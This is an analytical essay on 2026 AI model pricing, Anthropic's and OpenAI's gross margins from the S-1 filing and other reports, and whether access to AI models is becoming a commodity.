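Rippling, which makes human resources software, moved much of its engineers' AI coding work from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's between May and October. Anthropic's share fell from 57% to 18%, while OpenAI's rose from 16% to 52%. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper.

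All of these customers buy a lot of AI, and several have an interest in publicising a good deal. Their discounts are probably larger than most companies could get, but they mean the list-price table overstates what the biggest buyers paid in late 2026, by different amounts for different sellers.

### Average prices paid

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, calculates an effective price, the amount its American customers actually pay per million tokens, which captures part of what list prices miss. This price fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

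Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, says the fall reflects both price cuts and customers moving to cheaper models. Customers switching models can change the average price even if no seller changes its prices. For example, if frontier models cost $1.50 per million tokens and all others cost $0.50, the average is $1.03 when frontier models handle 53% of the tokens. If their share drops to 45%, the average falls to $0.95, about 8% less. The average can also rise when many customers move to an expensive new model.

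Those shares come from Ramp's data, in which frontier models fell from about 53% of use in early August to 45% by September. Even if the other models had been free, that shift alone could have lowered the average price by only 15%. Over roughly the same period, the average price customers paid fell 38% at OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22% at Anthropic, to $0.90. Unless each company's customers switched away from frontier models much faster than the market as a whole, something else must have contributed. OpenAI's price cut on Luna and customers switching models within each group are both likely causes, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

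Ramp's averages are also far below blended list prices, even for mid-priced models such as Sonnet 5 ($3.60). The most likely reason is prompt caching, since an agent sends the same long conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose 95% of an agent's tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 are cached input at $0.20 per million, 4% are new input added to the cache at $5, and 1% are output at $20. The average is $0.59 per million, less than a tenth of the model's $7.20 blended price. A company's average price could therefore fall sharply as it uses more agents, with no change in list prices or models.

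Roytburg links a jump in Anthropic's average price to the launch of Fable 5 in March, but that launch date is probably wrong. A pricing guide on DEV Community dates the release to 9 June, and Tunguz still listed Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's flagship in May. If Fable 5 came out after March, something else caused the March peak in Ramp's data.

Only 3.6% of Ramp's customers used open-source or Chinese models, which were the cheapest. These models may still have affected prices, since OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Friar would also like to charge large customers for completed work instead of by the token, which would make Ramp's measure much harder to calculate.

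### The best models of 2023 and late 2026

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it came out in March 2023. The best models of November 2026 cost $8 and $40. For a mix of 80% input and 20% output tokens, the price fell from $36 to $14.40 per million, a 2.5-fold drop in 44 months, or about 22% a year.

Prices moved far more than that in between. OpenAI's flagship price fell 12-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then rose nearly fivefold by GPT-6.2 Astra. The same comparison made in August 2025 would have shown prices falling steadily and rapidly towards zero.

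The result also depends on the blend of input and output. Input prices fell 3.75-fold but output prices only 1.5-fold, so a customer using equal amounts of each would have seen prices fall 1.9-fold. Reasoning models produce a lot of text, and sellers bill the intermediate reasoning as output. The choice of "best" model also affects the result. OpenAI sold GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.2, for $21/$168 in December 2025. Its blended price of $50.40 was higher than GPT-4's had been.

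Even so, buyers in 2026 were getting a more capable product. The standard GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, while GPT-6 Astra can take in 1.05 million, though OpenAI charges double for input once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents. GPT-4 could not do such work, so the 2.5-fold fall in the price of the best available model greatly understates how much more a customer can now buy with the same money.

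## Lab margins and whether model access is a commodity

Jaipuria's 2024 essay describes how falling prices help companies that buy access to models, but not how they affect the labs that sell it. If prices fall faster than the labs' costs, cheap models may not last. Jaipuria later wrote an article on margins, *The State of AI Gross Margins in 2025*. In March 2026 he also shared a figure from Forbes that a customer on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan for Claude Code, its coding agent, could use about $5,000 of compute, up from $2,000. This seemed to show a large subsidy.

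Whether Anthropic loses money on such a customer depends on what it costs to serve one. Outsiders had only leaks and estimates of that cost until Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

### Gross margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers, but not the cost of research and training. Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that Anthropic's was -94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. In December 2025 the company expected a margin of 40% for that year, ten percentage points below an earlier goal.

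Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a public share sale, shows a much higher margin. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is a gross margin of 85%, which matches the figure in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

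Anthropic's cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was about $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12%. To reach 40% for the whole of 2025, Anthropic would have needed a margin of nearly 50% in the second half. That is plausible, although the earlier forecast may have counted costs differently.

OpenAI's gross margin, by contrast, fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, against a forecast of 46%, Muppidi reports. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, OpenAI attributed this largely to unexpectedly high demand, which forced it to buy expensive computing capacity at the last minute.

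Yet OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after paying for servers, doubled from 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025, according to SaaStr's *Have AI Gross Margins Really Turned the Corner*. The two measures must cover different costs. The gross margin most likely includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which a margin calculated on paying customers alone would exclude.

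### How margins can rise while prices fall

A lab's margin can grow while its prices fall, as long as its costs fall faster. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 on serving them, for a gross margin of 40%. If it cuts the price to $5 and its cost drops to $1, the margin doubles to 80%, although its gross profit is still $4 per million tokens.

Something like this happened at Anthropic, where the list price of Opus models fell by two-thirds between May 2025 and May 2026. The company's cost of serving customers fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Better chips and more efficient models, which Jaipuria expected to lower prices, also lower a lab's own costs.

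Keeping chips busier also lowers the cost per token. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) points out that a price cut reduces gross margin unless better hardware or busier machines make up for it.

Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare this to an airline that leases planes and has to pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. When demand grows faster than expected, revenue rises while most costs stay the same. If demand exceeds the contracted capacity, the company has to buy more at short notice and pay extra for it.

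Anthropic went through both situations in 2026. The table combines figures from Strauss and O'Reilly and from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Compute in the table includes training and research as well as serving customers.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | -$1.7 billion |
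| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | -$567 million |

According to Lorica (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic earned only about 40 cents per dollar of compute in early 2025. The decline in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost far more than capacity under the company's long contracts. OpenAI had the same problem a year earlier.

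Price cuts did less damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced growth by about a tenth.

The filing does not give the number of tokens Anthropic processed or its cost per token, an omission Strauss and O'Reilly complain about. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since 2025 came from cheaper computing and how much from customers choosing more profitable models.

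### Heavy users of a $200 plan

The $5,000 in the Forbes figure is most likely the value of a subscriber's tokens at Anthropic's list prices. If so, it overstates what the subscriber costs Anthropic, because list prices include the company's profit margin.

If serving a token costs 15% of its list price, the same as Anthropic's cost share of revenue in the first half of 2026, a subscriber who uses $5,000 of tokens costs Anthropic $750 and pays $200, a loss of $550. At that rate, the plan breaks even at about $1,333 of usage at list price ($200 divided by 0.15). Anthropic makes a gross profit on the plan if the average subscriber uses less than that, even if it loses money on the heaviest users.

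The true share may be lower than 15%, since discounts and subscriptions bring in less than list price for the same tokens. Long coding sessions may also cost more or less to serve than other work.

The rise from $2,000 to $5,000 doesn't necessarily mean a larger subsidy either. At the 88% cost share of early 2025, $2,000 of usage would have cost Anthropic $1,760, more than twice the $750 that $5,000 of usage costs at 15%. The heaviest users were probably still getting a subsidy in 2026, but a much smaller one than the comparison of $200 with $5,000 suggests.

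### Why a lab with a high gross margin can still lose money

Gross margin leaves out most of what a lab spends. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after paying to serve its customers. Its other operating costs came to about $14.6 billion, so it lost $693 million from operations. At least $6.5 billion of those costs was compute not used to serve paying customers, much of it presumably for training and research.

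Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* applies the same reasoning to a single model, GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model for only four months. Epoch finds that GPT-5's gross profit in that time was probably less than OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before launch. A model can therefore earn more than it costs to run and still be replaced before it pays for its own development. Epoch adds that such a model may still be a good investment, because it attracts customers and investors and because some of the research carries over to later models.

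Anthropic reported a much larger net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which have little to do with selling models. Convertible notes are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed these investors, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though the company pays no cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period, according to Sacra.

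The third-quarter operating loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's adjusted margin, which also excludes share-based pay, was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

These adjustments matter when judging forecasts. SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over 1B* appeared before the accounts were public and built its estimates from individual products, subscription tiers and types of customer. Anthropic's official operating result did not show the profit in the title, but the forecast looks about right once the donation charge is removed. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because Anthropic would have to pay its staff some other way if it stopped giving them shares.

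### Jaipuria on commodities and moats

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as interchangeable between suppliers, so competition pushes its price towards cost. In an early article on how startups can defend themselves, Jaipuria warned that the model layer could commoditize them, because a startup that offers little beyond someone else's model is easy to copy. In his 2024 essay, he applied similar reasoning to the models themselves and expected the prices of equally good models to converge.

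By early 2026, many investors feared that AI would turn all software into a commodity. In *Moats in the Age of AI*, Jaipuria responds with the framework from Hamilton Helmer's book *7 Powers*, which describes seven ways companies protect their profits from competitors.

| Power | Where the advantage comes from | What Jaipuria expects AI to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scale economies | Larger volume lowers the cost per unit | Weaken them for applications; they remain for models and infrastructure |
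| Network economies | Each new user makes the product more useful to others | Weaken shallow networks; busy, trusted marketplaces last |
| Counter-positioning | Incumbents can't copy a newcomer's business model without hurting their own | Help startups get going |
| Switching costs | Leaving costs the customer money, time and risk | Weaken them considerably |
| Branding | A trusted name saves buyers the work of comparing products | Weaken brands built on marketing; a reputation for reliability lasts |
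| Cornered resource | Rivals can't get an asset such as exclusive data | Make truly exclusive data more valuable |
| Process power | A company has improved its routines over many years | Weaken generic routines; those built on private data last |

Switching costs had been the main defence of many software companies. Jaipuria argues that AI agents can now move a customer's data, rewrite the connections to other software and run the old and new systems side by side. He writes that some risk remains, but most customers will "no longer feel held hostage by vendors". He names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that still benefit from scale.

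Jaipuria's positions are mostly compatible. High development costs can keep the number of leading labs small, but those labs may still have to cut prices if their models are equally good. Scale would then protect OpenAI and Anthropic from small rivals, but not from each other or from Google.

Even the protection from smaller rivals looks incomplete, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the leading models at a fraction of their price. Anthropic's accounts are mixed evidence too. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold as the company grew, then fell in the third quarter of 2026 while the company was still growing quickly.

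Jaipuria's argument about switching costs leaves a gap, because it concerns business software but applies at least as well to models. A company that uses a model through an API can often switch suppliers by changing the connection, adjusting its prompts and rerunning its tests, and agents can do much of that work. Jaipuria also expects agents to compare products on price and performance, which would weaken a lab's brand. If he is right on both points, a lab that falls behind has little besides scale to keep its customers.

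### Do high margins disprove the commodity argument?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that models will tend to become low-margin infrastructure. Several labs keep producing models of similar quality, and a model, unlike a social network, doesn't become more useful to one customer because others use it. On this view, most of the profit will go to companies that build products on top of the models.

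AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* also argues that selling models offers little room for lasting profit. It predicts that labs will look for profit in applications and in services built into their customers' operations, and that they will deliberately create switching costs. Jaipuria, by contrast, expects AI to make switching costs harder to maintain.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence against Evans's view so far. Its gross margin was 85%, which means customers paid on average almost seven times what it cost to serve them. Its revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so these prices did not drive buyers away. SemiAnalysis also lists pricing power among Anthropic's strengths.

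That margin alone doesn't settle the argument, because Anthropic also has to pay to develop its models. After those costs and its other expenses, it roughly broke even over the first nine months of 2026. Evans could reasonably say that a business with such large, recurring development costs is not earning an exceptional profit. He is also predicting where the market will end up, and one year of rapid growth is weak evidence of that.

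A shortage of computing capacity could also keep prices high for a while. When there isn't enough oil, producers earn large profits even though one barrel is much like another. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term compute suggests capacity was tight in 2026. Its margins may partly reflect that scarcity, and could shrink as the industry builds more data centres.

Early in the year, the opposite worry appeared in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), where May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted that labs would raise prices because they were going public. Flagship prices did rise for several months. But Anthropic cut the price of its top model in November, soon after filing to go public, which suggests that competition limited how much it could charge.

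### Customers who switch and customers who stay

The most direct test of whether model access is a commodity is whether customers switch when a rival offers something as good for less. Replit and Rippling moved much of their spending from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026, partly because of lower prices. Sacra reports that many companies use both suppliers and shift work between them as new models come out.

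Quality seems to matter as much as price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to the unpopularity of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer, so the slowdown may have had other causes. But if model quality was the main cause, customers were willing to pay for a better model and could easily switch when another lab made one.

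Other customers move to open-weight models. Dawn Capital's *The AI cost conversation just changed* describes companies that launch a product on a leading closed model, learn what they need from it, then transfer the work to an open one. The legal AI company Harvey found that its customised version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did 7% better than Claude Opus 4.7 on legal tasks at a tenth of the cost. Harvey designed the benchmark, and Dawn Capital is an investment firm, so this is hardly a neutral test. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5. Such cases were still uncommon among the American businesses in Ramp's data.

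A lab can also lose customers by competing with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Jaipuria had warned startups about similar moves. Spellbook's response shows that a lab that follows the strategy in *Up the Stack* and sells applications gives other application companies a reason to buy their models elsewhere.

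Overall, though, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left or cut back. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). These are strong signs of demand, but they don't show that customers are tied to Anthropic, since a company can spend nine times as much on Claude and still increase its spending on GPT models faster.

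Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. The company has been offering lower prices to those who accept multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which is a way to create switching costs. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

Anthropic's own obligations are far larger and harder to cancel. It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Tully calculates that 70% of the value of its main infrastructure deals cannot be cancelled.

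This makes Anthropic's profits sensitive to price. A 20% price cut across all its products would have removed about $3.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, more than its adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. To make up the lost revenue, Anthropic would have needed customers to use 25% more, and it was already buying extra capacity at high prices to serve the customers it had.
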